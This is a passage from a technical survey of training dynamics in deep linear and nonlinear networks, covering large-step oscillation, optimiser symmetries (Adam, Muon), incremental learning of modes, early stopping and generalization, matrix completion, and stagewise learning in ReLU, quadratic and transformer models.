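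*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if the layers' singular vectors are aligned and the learning rate lies between two of these limits, the stronger modes can oscillate while the weaker ones settle. At a learning rate of 0.17 in the running example, the strongest mode's amplitude alternates between about 2.18 and 3.59, while the others settle at 2 and 1. At 0.2 this two-step cycle is unstable, and the amplitude follows a longer cycle. This fits the paper's simulations, in which the period doubles repeatedly until the oscillation becomes chaotic.

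Any imbalance between layers keeps shrinking as long as the error oscillates. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the imbalance decreases for a range of large step sizes, including when the last layer starts at zero and the others start at a small multiple of the identity.

Oscillation can also enlarge weights that gradient flow would leave near zero. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies networks that add the outputs of several parallel pathways, each a chain of layers. With small steps and three or more layers, the pathway that starts largest learns the mode first. The error then vanishes, so the other pathways stay near zero.

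Large steps prevent the error from vanishing. In the cycle between 2.18 and 3.59, the error alternates between 0.82 and $-0.59$ and averages about 0.12. Because this average is positive, a second pathway near zero keeps growing slowly. Sharing the mode between pathways reduces the curvature, and the oscillation stops once the curvature is low enough for the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.17, two three-layer pathways reach this point when they carry about 2.66 and 0.34. If two factors of the second pathway are exactly zero, this process cannot move it.

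Kim and Lee prove that splitting a mode equally between $H$ pathways of depth $L$ multiplies the curvature by $H^{2/L - 1}$. This nearly halves the curvature for two pathways of 20 layers, a case they also simulated. For two-layer pathways the factor is 1, so splitting a balanced mode doesn't improve stability.

### Which zeros do Adam and Muon preserve?

Adam averages each weight's recent gradients and divides the average by an estimate of their typical size. A weight whose gradient has always been zero doesn't move, so a zero hidden unit stays at zero. Ziyin notes that Adam-type methods can also be drawn to the saddles that symmetry creates. But if we set a unit to zero during training, the averages left over from earlier steps can move it again.

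Adam treats each weight separately, so it can break a zero that depends on a combination of weights. Suppose an active mode has the input direction $(2, 1)/\sqrt5$, and the gradient for a unit's incoming weights points along it. Adam's first step is nearly the same size for both weights, so it points along $(1, 1)$. That step has a component along $(1, -2)/\sqrt5$, which could be the input direction of an inactive mode. Similarly, if one unit's weights are the sum of two others', its gradient is also the sum of theirs, but its Adam step generally isn't. The network can then exceed the rank limit that gradient descent would have kept.

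Muon instead processes the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. It is designed to keep the gradient's singular vectors and set all its non-zero singular values to 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which does this exactly and without momentum. Directions with a zero gradient stay at zero, and rotating the weights rotates the step, so it preserves the same zeros and linear relations as full-batch gradient descent.

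| Condition at the start | Gradient descent | Adam | Spectral gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden unit has only zero weights | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Two hidden units are identical | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| One unit is the sum of two others | Preserved | Generally broken | Preserved |
| A mode along the coordinate axes is zero (aligned start, whitened inputs) | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
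| A mode along other directions is zero (whitened inputs) | Preserved | Generally broken | Preserved |

The table assumes exact arithmetic and training on the full dataset. Rounding matters more for spectral gradient descent than for ordinary gradient descent, because the spectral method can enlarge a tiny error in the gradient to a full-sized step. Dragutinović and colleagues report that once the network had learned some modes, the update usually contained noise in every direction. This noise made the optimiser oscillate, and adding momentum didn't stop the oscillations. Muon uses a few steps of an iterative approximation, which can enlarge a very small singular value only by a limited factor.

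### Does Muon learn the modes in order?

Spectral gradient descent learns all active modes together, so the staircase disappears. In the continuous limit for a two-layer network, each factor of an active mode grows at speed 1, whatever the mode's strength $s$. From a tiny positive start, the mode's amplitude is about $t^2$ until it reaches $s$ at time $\sqrt s$. Dragutinović and colleagues credit the underlying result to Vasudeva and colleagues, and prove it for whitened inputs and an aligned start.

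In the running example, the amplitudes are $(1, 1, 1)$ at time 1, $(2, 2, 1)$ at time 1.41 and $(3, 2, 1)$ at time 1.73, so the weakest mode reaches its final value first. The losses at these times are 2.5, 0.5 and 0. They happen to match the losses at the saddles that gradient descent passes, but the network isn't near those saddles and the loss has no plateaus.

Under this optimiser, the starting size also hardly matters as long as it isn't zero. The mode is learned at about time $\sqrt s$ whether its factors start at $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-12}$, whereas with gradient descent the smaller start would double the time. A mode that starts at exactly zero still never moves.

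## Does learning only some components improve prediction?

Learning only the strong modes improves prediction if they reflect the real pattern in the data and the weak modes are mostly noise. The matrix $M$ comes from a finite number of examples, so a network that reproduces it exactly also reproduces any noise in the examples' outputs. How well the network predicts new data depends on how close $W$ is to the true relationship between inputs and outputs.

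### Strong signal, weak noise

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, made this argument precise. They assume that the outputs come from a true matrix $\bar W$ with only a few modes, plus random noise. On whitened inputs, the network's target is $M = \bar W + Z$, where $Z$ has independent Gaussian entries. The test loss, or error on new inputs, is $\tfrac12\|W - \bar W\|_F^2$ up to a constant factor.

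Suppose there are $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and each entry of $Z$ has variance $1/n$. For large $n$, the singular values of the noise spread between 0 and 2. A true mode of strength $\bar s > 1$ appears in $M$ with its strength inflated to $\bar s + 1/\bar s$. Its directions in $M$ also differ from the true ones, with an overlap of $1 - 1/\bar s^2$ (the product of the overlaps on the input and output sides). A true mode with $\bar s \le 1$ produces no singular value above the noise, and none of the strongest directions in $M$ resembles it.

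If the running example is the true matrix, the weakest mode lies exactly at this threshold:

| True strength | Strength in $M$ | Overlap with the true directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 |

For $n = 100$, the test loss starts at 7. It falls to 3.67 when the network has learned the strongest mode of $M$, and to 3.04 when it has learned the two strongest. If training continues until $W = M$, the test loss rises to about 50, which is half the sum of the squared noise entries.

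A two-layer network whose weights start small enough learns the two real modes before the noise, so stopping training between the two gives a test loss close to 3.04. A one-layer network can't do this on whitened inputs, because at any given time it has learned the same fraction of every mode. Its best test loss is about 6.14, which it reaches after learning 12% of each mode.

Lampinen and Ganguli found that the aligned solution predicts the test error of randomly initialised networks well. They conclude that the best test error under early stopping depends mainly on the task and the noise, not on network size, as long as the network is large enough to fit the data. In the example, two hidden units are enough to reach a test error of 3.04, and a hundred do no better. The theory also explains why networks learn real data faster than random data. Stronger modes grow sooner, and pure noise has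 no singular value above 2 in this example.

Early stopping still doesn't give the lowest possible test loss, because the noise makes each real mode look stronger than it is and gradient descent overshoots. Training drives the amplitudes of the two real modes towards 3.33 and 2.5, but the best values are 2.67 and 1.5, which would lower the test loss to 2.32. Lampinen and Ganguli also use their theory to derive a different learning algorithm that provably outperforms gradient descent.

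### When to stop

Early stopping can help a one-layer network too if some input directions vary more than others. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, solved this case for a single output. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the input along some direction. The expected squared error in the network's weight for that direction is

$$(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_0^2)\,e^{-2\lambda t} + \frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2,$$

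where $\sigma_w^2$, $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ are the variances of the true weights, the starting weights and the noise. The first term shrinks as the network learns the true weight, and the second grows as it fits the noise.

Suppose $\sigma_w^2 = 5$, $\sigma_\epsilon^2 = 1$ and training starts at zero. For $\lambda = 1$, full training lowers the error from 5 to 1, and stopping at time 1.8 would lower it to 0.83. For $\lambda = 0.1$, full training doubles the error from 5 to 10, but stopping at time 4.1 would lower it to 3.3. The network learns weak directions slowly, so early stopping avoids most of the damage there, although no single stopping time is ideal for every direction.

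Advani and Saxe found that overfitting is worst when there are as many examples as weights. The inputs then have many directions with a tiny but non-zero $\lambda$, where the noise term is largest. With far more or far fewer examples, the smallest non-zero $\lambda$ is well above zero. The best stopping time grows roughly with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

### Directions in which the inputs do not vary

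If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, the training data don't vary in some directions. In those directions $\lambda = 0$, so a one-layer network never changes its weights along them. Advani and Saxe call these directions a frozen subspace. Each frozen weight has a permanent expected error of $\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_0^2$.

Starting at zero removes only the second part. The first part remains because the examples contain no information about the true weights in these directions. With 100 weights, 50 examples and both variances equal to 1, the frozen half adds an average error of 1 per weight when training starts from random weights and 0.5 when it starts from zero. In the published version of the paper, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) conclude that large networks with limited data need small starting weights to predict well.

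Deeper networks also have frozen weights, but only in the first layer. If every training input is perpendicular to a direction $v$, then $Mv = 0$ and $\Sigma v = 0$. The gradient of the first layer ends in the factor $M - W\Sigma$, so $W_1 v$ never changes. If $W_1 v$ starts at zero, the network's output never depends on the input's component along $v$. The other layers don't need to start at zero too, because there is nothing to learn along $v$.

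The later layers do change, which can amplify the effect of a frozen weight. Suppose a hidden unit's weight from the frozen direction is 0.01 and its outgoing weight also starts at 0.01. As the unit learns the strongest mode of the running example, its outgoing weight grows to about 1.73. The unit's response to the frozen direction therefore grows from 0.0001 to 0.017, although the data provide no reason for any response. The error would be a hundred times larger if the frozen weight started at 1.

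*Minnorm training* (2018) tested removing such weights in deep linear networks with too few examples to determine the solution. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 1. A training method that shrinks weights in the frozen directions ended with a lower test error than gradient descent, and eventually matched a linear model with those weights deleted by hand.

Frozen directions also help explain why very large networks can avoid overfitting. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out that if a network learns only in a limited set of directions, random differences between training sets can affect it only through those directions. Adding weights that never learn therefore doesn't make the predictions more sensitive to the training set.

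### Experiments with missing data

Matrix completion is a clearer test, because the network has to predict entries missing from the training data. In a one-layer model, the loss doesn't depend on the missing entries, so they keep their starting values. In a product of matrices, each weight affects many entries, so fitting the known ones also changes the missing ones.

Jacot and colleagues trained deep linear networks on 180 of the 900 entries (20%) of a 30 by 30 matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix has 59 free parameters, so the known entries usually determine the rest if the solution has rank 1. They varied the size of the starting weights and averaged the results over seven random seeds.

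With large starting weights, in the lazy regime, the final matrices had almost full rank. Their error on the missing entries was about the same as that of predicting zero everywhere, or worse. One-layer behaviour would produce this result, since the missing entries stay near their random starting values. With small starting weights, the test error approached zero. Wider networks switched more sharply between the two outcomes. The task suits the theory because the true matrix has low rank, which small starting weights favour, and the known entries contain no noise.

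Gissin and colleagues tried matrix sensing, where each example gives a weighted sum of the target's entries instead of a single entry. The target was a 50 by 50 matrix of rank 4, and the models' singular values started at about 0.0001. They used two dataset sizes, both with fewer examples than the matrix's 2,500 entries. The one-layer model failed with both, because all five of the singular values they tracked ended up non-zero when only four should have. Deeper models learned the singular values incrementally.

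With the smaller dataset, the singular values already learned also shifted whenever a new one appeared. Gissin and colleagues suggest that a network has to refit its whole solution at each new rank, so recovery requires enough time between learning one mode and the next. They judged recovery by the singular values rather than by the error on new measurements.

They also trained diagonal linear networks to classify 200 random examples with 100 inputs each, only four of which affected the label. Smaller starting weights and greater depth produced sparser solutions, closer in form to the true rule.

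The autoencoder experiment by Gidel and colleagues, described earlier, is weaker evidence. They trained on 1,000 examples and reported that the two-layer network recovered the underlying matrix better than the one-layer model did. But they measured error as the distance from $W$ to the noise-free covariance of the inputs. An autoencoder's loss is lowest when $W$ is the identity, so a small distance doesn't show that the network would reconstruct new inputs well.

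### Low rank or small norm?

When many matrices fit the known entries, theorists disagree about how to describe the one that gradient descent finds. Gunasekar and colleagues proposed the nuclear-norm conjecture and proved it in 2017 for measurement matrices that commute. Arora and colleagues studied deeper products in 2019 and argued instead that minimising a norm can't explain the outcome. Li and colleagues refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture with a counterexample, which leaves open whether some other norm would work.

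*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) proves that, for some natural matrix completion problems, fitting the known entries can drive every norm of the learned matrix to infinity while its rank essentially falls to its minimum. This happens at any depth of at least two, with a probability of at least one half over small random starts.

A 2 by 2 problem shows how this can happen. Let

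$$W = \begin{pmatrix} w & y \\ z & x \end{pmatrix},$$

where the known entries require $y = z = 1$ and $x = 0$, and $w$ is missing. The completion with the smallest norm has $w = 0$. Any exact solution has determinant $wx - yz = -1$. But from a balanced start with a positive determinant, gradient flow can't make the determinant negative, because $W$ would have to lose rank on the way. So $wx$ must stay larger than $yz$. As $y$ and $z$ approach 1 and $x$ approaches 0, $w$ has to grow without limit. When $x = 0.01$, for example, $w$ is already at least about 100.

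At the same time, $W$ gets closer and closer to a matrix of rank 1. Replacing $x$ by $yz/w$ would make the determinant zero and change $x$ by less than $|x|$. The probability is one half because roughly half of all random starts have a positive determinant.

*Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) restates the theorem and suggests that minimising rank is a more useful description than minimising a norm. Minimising a norm still describes some models, such as two-layer diagonal networks, which find the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. A preference for low rank also doesn't guarantee good predictions. In the 2 by 2 problem, it leads to an ever larger prediction for the missing entry, which helps only if the true matrix is close to rank 1.

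### Weak modes that matter

A weak mode can be real structure rather than noise. A real mode below Lampinen and Ganguli's threshold is too weak to recover from the data. Even without noise, a mode can be weak because it represents a rare case.

*The Accuracy Well* studies tasks in which each input has a single correct output, with a separate coordinate for every input and every output. The strength of each mode is then the square root of the number of inputs that share an output. Suppose nine inputs belong to output A, four to output B and one to output C. The strengths are 3, 2 and 1, as in the running example. Learning the first two modes reduces the loss from 7 to 0.5. All the remaining loss comes from the one input that belongs to C, for which the network still outputs all zeros.

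Weaker modes also matter on real images. *The Accuracy Well* compares the training accuracy of the full linear target with that of its strongest mode alone, after centring and whitening the inputs:

| Dataset | Full target | Strongest mode alone |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.9% | 20.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.1% | 20.0% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 18.0% |
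| CIFAR-100 | 44.2% | 1.9% |

A classifier using a single mode can predict at most two classes, so it can't score much above 20% with ten equally common classes or 2% with a hundred. The low scores mostly reflect this limit. They don't show how many modes a good classifier needs. Because they are training accuracies, they also don't show whether the weakest modes help on new images.

### How accuracy can fall while the loss improves

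The gap between these two accuracies explains the temporary drop in accuracy mentioned earlier, which begins while the weights are still tiny. In a wide two-layer network that starts from tiny random weights, the average amplitude of a mode of strength $s$ is initially proportional to $\sinh(2st)$. At time 0.1, the three amplitudes in the running example have the ratio 3.2 : 2.0 : 1, close to the target's 3 : 2 : 1, so the network makes nearly the same choices as the fully trained one. By time 2, the ratio is about 3,000 : 55 : 1, so the strongest mode dominates.

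Random cross-talk makes the drop worse. In the 14-input task, the correct response to C's input grows like $e^{2t}$, but the accidental response of output A to the same input grows like $e^{4t}$. With $H$ hidden units, the accidental response starts smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt H$, so it catches up at $t \approx \tfrac14 \ln H$, which is 2.3 for 10,000 units. If the weights are still tiny by then, about half of all random starts will misclassify the rare input until the mode for C grows.

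*The Accuracy Well* proves an extreme version for large two-layer networks that learn a random assignment of inputs to outputs. In the limit of small starting weights and a large task, accuracy rises to 100% during training, falls to zero, then returns to 100%. It recovers only if the number of hidden units exceeds about 63% of the number of inputs, because a random assignment uses about that fraction of the possible outputs and each output used needs its own mode. If every output belongs to exactly one input, all the modes are equally strong and a two-layer network's accuracy never falls.

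For three or more layers, the proof covers the rise and fall in accuracy from a random start, but not the recovery. In experiments on MNIST, accuracy fell in linear networks with two and three layers but not in a one-layer model. On whitened inputs, a one-layer model moves in a straight line towards the target, so its training accuracy cannot fall by more than the target's own error rate.

In all these cases, the full target is the better classifier, but *The Accuracy Well* also constructs a small example in which it is worse. Eight points from three classes are evenly spaced on a circle. The strongest mode alone (strength 0.375) classifies six of them correctly. Adding the second mode (strength 0.144) brings the matrix closer to the target but reduces the number classified correctly to five. This can happen because the squared loss depends on how close the outputs are to the labels, whereas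 accuracy depends only on which output is largest.

Narrow networks can show a similar conflict without a specially chosen dataset. On random assignments, some reached very high accuracy early in training and then settled much lower, even though the loss kept falling. A narrow two-layer network ends with only the strongest modes, which here belong to the most common outputs. Early in training, it still contains weak traces of the other modes, which can be enough to rank the correct output first.

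## Do nonlinear networks also learn one unit at a time?

Some nonlinear networks learn one unit at a time, and their units can be more sharply separated in time than the modes of a two-layer linear network. A linear network that starts from small weights learns one direction at a time, and all its hidden units contribute to each direction. In quadratic networks and some attention models, one whole unit grows while the others stay near zero. ReLU networks behave more like linear ones. Tanh networks follow the linear pattern at first, but may depart from it once their weights are no longer small.

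### Which zeros survive a nonlinearity?

A hidden unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero if its activation function is zero at zero, as ReLU and tanh are. The sigmoid function equals $\tfrac12$ at zero, so a sigmoid unit with zero weights outputs $\tfrac12$ for every input. Training can use this constant output to correct the network's average prediction. This moves the unit's outgoing weights away from zero, and then its incoming weights.

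A softmax attention head can start learning with its key and value matrices at zero, as the ZerO scheme showed. But if its key and query matrices both start at exactly zero, they stay there, because each one's gradient contains the other as a factor. The head then attends equally to every position throughout training.

Training doesn't generally preserve linear dependence between units in a ReLU layer. Suppose three ReLU units have incoming weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, so the third unit's weights are the sum of the other two. On the input $(1,-1)$ their outputs are 1, 0 and 0, so the third output isn't the sum of the other two, as it would be in a linear layer, where the outputs are 1, $-1$ and 0. The third unit's outgoing weights therefore no longer change by the sum of the other two units' changes, and training can break the relation. The relation thus doesn't limit the rank of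 a ReLU layer as it does in a linear layer.

### Why one unit outgrows the others

A two-layer linear network learns different directions at different times, because the strongest direction in the data grows fastest in every unit. Zhang and colleagues describe a second mechanism, in which some units grow before others because of differences in their starting weights.

A quadratic unit squares its weighted input, so it contributes $v\,(u \cdot x)^2$ to the output. While all the weights are small,

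$$\frac{dv}{dt} = u^T S u, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = 2v\,S u,$$

where the matrix $S$ holds the correlations between the desired output and products of pairs of inputs. With a single input and $S = 1$, a unit that starts with $u = \sqrt2\,v$ keeps that ratio and obeys $dv/dt = 2v^2$. Doubling the unit of speed gives the simplest version of the equation:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t} .$$

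If two units start at 0.02 and 0.01, the larger one reaches $1/(50 - 49) = 1$ at time 49, when the smaller one is only at $1/(100 - 49) \approx 0.0196$. If both start ten times smaller, the larger one reaches 1 at time 499, and by then the smaller one has again roughly doubled, to 0.002. Under the linear equation $dv/dt = v$, both units would grow by the same factor, so the smaller one would be at 0.5 when the larger one reached 1, however much both starting values were scaled down.

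The difference comes from the number of weights in each product. A quadratic unit multiplies three weights, the outgoing weight once and the incoming weight twice, so its contribution grows like the $3/2$ power of its total squared weight. Splitting the same total equally between two units gives only $2 \times (1/2)^{3/2} \approx 0.71$ of the contribution. In a two-layer linear network, the contribution is proportional to the total squared weight, so splitting it does not reduce the contribution and many units can share a mode.

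Zhang and colleagues derive the separation for quadratic units with several inputs, assuming that $S$ has both positive and negative eigenvalues. If the initial weights are Gaussian with scale $\alpha$, then when one unit reaches order one, all the others are still of order $\alpha$. In a two-layer linear network, by contrast, the second direction has by then grown to a fractional power of $\alpha$.

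The data still determine which direction grows fastest within the winning unit. While $v$ is positive, $u$ turns towards the eigenvector of $S$ with the largest positive eigenvalue. By the same derivation, if the two largest eigenvalues are 3 and 2, the weaker component has size $\alpha^{1/3}$ when the stronger one reaches order one, the same power as in the linear network.

Linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax, also multiplies three weights in each head: value, key and query. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model with ten heads on in-context linear regression. Each training sequence contained input-output pairs from a new linear rule, followed by an input whose output the model had to predict. With two-dimensional inputs, one head had large weights during the middle plateau and two heads had large weights at the end.

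### Telling the two mechanisms apart

If the units learn at different times because their starting values differ, adding units should shorten the plateaus, because the largest starting values then lie closer together. The two largest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution average 1.54 and 1.00, and the two largest of 100 average 2.51 and 2.15. If the units start at $\alpha$ times these values and grow independently, the scalar equation gives a rough estimate of the delay between the first unit's rapid growth and the second's, which is $0.35/\alpha$ with 10 units and $0.07/\alpha$ with 100.

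Making the target's strengths equal should also have different effects, because it removes the only thing that separates directions in a two-layer linear network but leaves the units' starting values different. Zhang and colleagues tested both predictions in simulations with three strengths.

| Change | Two-layer linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More hidden units or heads | Loss curve hardly changes | Plateaus become shorter |
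| Equal strengths in the target | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus become shorter but do not disappear |

The results match the predictions. They also imply that adding heads to linear self-attention speeds up learning in a way that adding units to a linear network doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the same rule, including the effects of width and equal strengths, applies to layers inside deep networks. A layer whose units are linear in their own weights should learn different directions at different times, while one whose units are quadratic should learn different units at different times. The aligned solution for three-layer linear networks seems to contradict part of this conjecture. Each layer is linear in its own weights, yet the network learns two equally strong modes at different times if they start at different sizes. The splitting calculation suggests a reason,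 because a mode in this network is also a product of three small weights. The total number of small weights in each product may therefore matter as well as the form of any single layer.

### Where tanh networks depart from the pattern

Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Training must start close to an invariant set with fewer effective units than the task needs, and the path out of each saddle must stay close to an invariant set with only a few more effective units. Large random initial weights violate the first condition. A tanh network with tiny initial weights satisfies the first but violates the second.

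Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so a tanh network begins by aligning all its units with one direction, as a linear network does. The units' weights then differ in size but are multiples of one another. In a linear network, such units would stay proportional and act as a single unit. In a tanh network, they stop being proportional once the weights are large enough for the nonlinearity to matter. For an input of 1, incoming weights of 0.01 and 0.02 give responses that differ by almost exactly a factor of two, but weights of 1 and 2 give responses of 0.76 and 0.96. The units then receive different gradients, and nothing keeps the network close to the saddle with one effective unit. That saddle still exists in the wide network, but training doesn't tend towards it.

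Zhang and colleagues trained 50 tanh units from weights of about $10^{-6}$ on a target made of two tanh units. The weights had rank 1 early in training, as expected, but the theory doesn't predict what happens after the first drop in the loss. They conclude that tanh networks probably don't have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. Changing the activation function to $z\tanh z$ restores the pattern, because this function is approximately $z^2$ near zero, so units separate as they do in a quadratic network. In a network of ten such units, one was large during the middle plateau and two at the end.

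### Shallow ReLU networks

ReLU units can stay proportional because doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles its output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) contrast this positive-scaling symmetry with tanh's sign-flip symmetry in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. When the incoming weights of all active ReLU units point along one ray from the origin, the network computes the same function as a single unit. Zhang and colleagues observed two-layer ReLU networks pausing in this state before a second ray appeared. They conjecture that ReLU networks separate directions, as linear networks do.

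They also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks, each with 1,000 hidden units, to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits. The loss fell in two steps, and each drop coincided with the growth of one singular value of the first layer. The third singular value stayed near zero.

The middle plateau was longest for digits that are hard to tell apart. The strengths that govern the linear network's two plateaus are 4.20 and 3.90 for 0 and 1, but 4.62 and 1.38 for 3 and 5, so the second component grows roughly a third as fast for 3 and 5 as for 0 and 1. The two networks have similar loss curves, which suggests that the linear account also describes the ReLU network here, although the weights started at about $10^{-6}$, far smaller than usual.

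ReLU networks can also fail in a way that two-layer linear networks generally don't. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which the first layer's weights align with a few misleading directions early in training, after which the network can't reach a global minimum.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how a deep ReLU network leaves the origin. Near the origin, doubling all the weights of an $L$-layer network multiplies its output by $2^L$. An escape direction is a set of relative weights that stays fixed as gradient flow enlarges the weights. The fastest escape direction lowers the loss most for a given total weight size.

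They prove that the deeper layers of the fastest escape direction are close to rank 1. Let $\sigma_i$ be the singular values of the weight matrix in layer $\ell$. Then

$$\frac{\sum_{i \ge 2} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i \ge 1} \sigma_i^2} \;\le\; \frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell} - c}, \qquad c = A\sqrt{2 \ln A},$$

for every layer with $\ell > c^2$. The constant $A$ is the product of the sizes of the input data and the loss gradient, divided by the escape speed. It is always at least 1. For large $\ell$, the largest singular value exceeds every other by a factor that grows at least like $\ell^{1/4}$, so doubling the guaranteed factor takes a layer 16 times deeper.

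In the proof, the total weight size is limited, so a layer passes on less of the signal if its activations are spread over several directions. Escape is fast only if few layers lose signal this way, so most layers must carry almost all of the signal in one direction. Once one layer does this, all later layers do too. ReLU also has less and less effect in these layers, because their inputs are mostly non-negative.

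The bound is weak at realistic depths. It is informative only when it falls below 1, which requires $\ell > 81c^2$. If $A = 2$, this holds only beyond layer 449. The theorem also describes the fastest escape direction but does not prove that training finds it.

The early layers needn't have rank 1. Bantzis and colleagues constructed an example with eight points evenly spaced on a circle and loss gradients that alternate in sign. In a three-layer network, the best escape direction with rank 1 in every layer has speed $\sqrt2 - 1 \approx 0.414$. A first layer of rank 2 allows a speed of 0.5, because its four active units can combine to respond to two opposite points and ignore the other six. In their experiments, which held the total weight size fixed, wider networks found the faster direction more often. In a deep linear network with a unique strongest mode, by contrast, the fastest escape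 direction always has rank 1 in every layer.

They also trained six-layer ReLU networks of width 1,000 on MNIST. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001, about 45 times smaller than under He initialisation, a common choice for ReLU networks. The loss showed two saddles. After the first escape, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training. The pattern was far clearer than the bound requires.

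Four-layer networks had less distinct plateaus. Smaller starting weights are enough to sharpen the separation in a linear network, but Bantzis and colleagues suggest that ReLU networks may also need greater depth. They conjecture that later escapes raise the "bottleneck rank", which is the smallest number of dimensions through which the network's function can pass at an intermediate stage. They have proved results only about the first escape.

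### Several features in one escape

Rawal and DeWeese's saddle-escape theory, which covers networks with smooth activation functions and a single output, adds a case in which several features don't appear in stages, even when the initial weights are tiny.

Near the origin these networks are almost linear, so the target affects them only through the vector of correlations between the inputs and the output. Suppose the target is the sum of three nonlinear features with strengths 3, 2 and 1 along perpendicular input directions, and the inputs are equally strong and uncorrelated. The features' contributions add up to a single correlation vector, and the network grows along it. Once the network has grown well beyond its starting size, its overlaps with the three features stay close to the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 until it escapes the origin. In the matrix-output running example, the same strengths belong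 to separate output directions, so the network can learn those directions one at a time.

Features can also cancel. Two equally strong features at a right angle give a combined vector 1.41 times as long as either one. At an angle of 170°, the combined vector is only 0.17 times as long as either one, so the first plateau lasts about eight times as long as it does at a right angle. Rawal and DeWeese tested this dependence in simulations with various feature angles and input correlations. Predictions from the length of the combined vector were off by 0.8% on average, compared with 49% for predictions from the sum of the separate strengths. With a single constant fitted on MNIST, the theory also predicted escape times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. If the contributions cancel exactly, the theory makes no prediction.

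This analysis covers training only until the network leaves the origin. The rest of the target may then produce further stages, but Rawal and DeWeese leave that question open, along with the case of several outputs.

### Evidence from transformers

Transformers combine attention, fully connected layers and skip connections, so neither mechanism applies to them directly. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adsera, Littwin and colleagues (2023) track the difference between the trained and initial weights. This difference can reveal a low-rank change that would be hidden in the trained weights alone, because random initial weights usually have full rank.

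"Transformers learn through gradual rank increase" proves that learning happens in stages for a simplified transformer with diagonal weight matrices, in which only the attention heads' weights are trained. For most of each stage, the weights stay near a saddle and the loss barely changes. The weights then escape the saddle quickly, and their rank rises by at most one. In experiments on transformers that don't satisfy these assumptions, the difference between the current and initial weights still had low rank, and its rank grew gradually.

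The experiments support the idea that transformers learn increasingly complex solutions, but a gradual rise in rank doesn't prove that training passed near saddles. A network in the lazy regime can also learn some components faster than others, without plateaus.

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) tracked individual attention heads as they trained single-block transformers on artificial sequences in which three groups of earlier positions help to predict the next item. All the heads first attended mainly to the most informative group. Later they specialised, with one head learning the second group and another eventually learning the third.

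The model therefore acquires attention patterns one at a time, but not because its heads grow one after another. Early in training, the heads compete for the same positions, much as all the units of a linear network first align with the strongest mode. The heads later specialise, which resembles the separation between units. A real attention model may thus combine the two mechanisms.

Networks with skip connections may also recruit whole layers as they learn. Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer linear and ReLU networks from small weights with different skip connections. When a connection bypassed one layer, that layer could stay near zero, and the network learned about as fast as one with three layers. When a connection bypassed two layers, the network behaved like one with two layers. They point out that large transformers can lose up to half of their deeper layers and keep their performance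 after a little fine-tuning. Those layers may never have been fully recruited, but they could also have become redundant for other reasons.

Ordinary starting weights are a harder test for this account, because many of the clearest staircases come from starting weights of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, and the plateaus fade as the weights get larger. Rawal and DeWeese cite reports of stepwise loss curves in practical architectures (residual networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers), observed while varying the initialisation or the strength of feature learning. At ordinary scales, complexity could still increase gradually even if the loss curve is smooth, so rank measurements like those of Boix-Adsera and colleagues are more informative than the loss alone.
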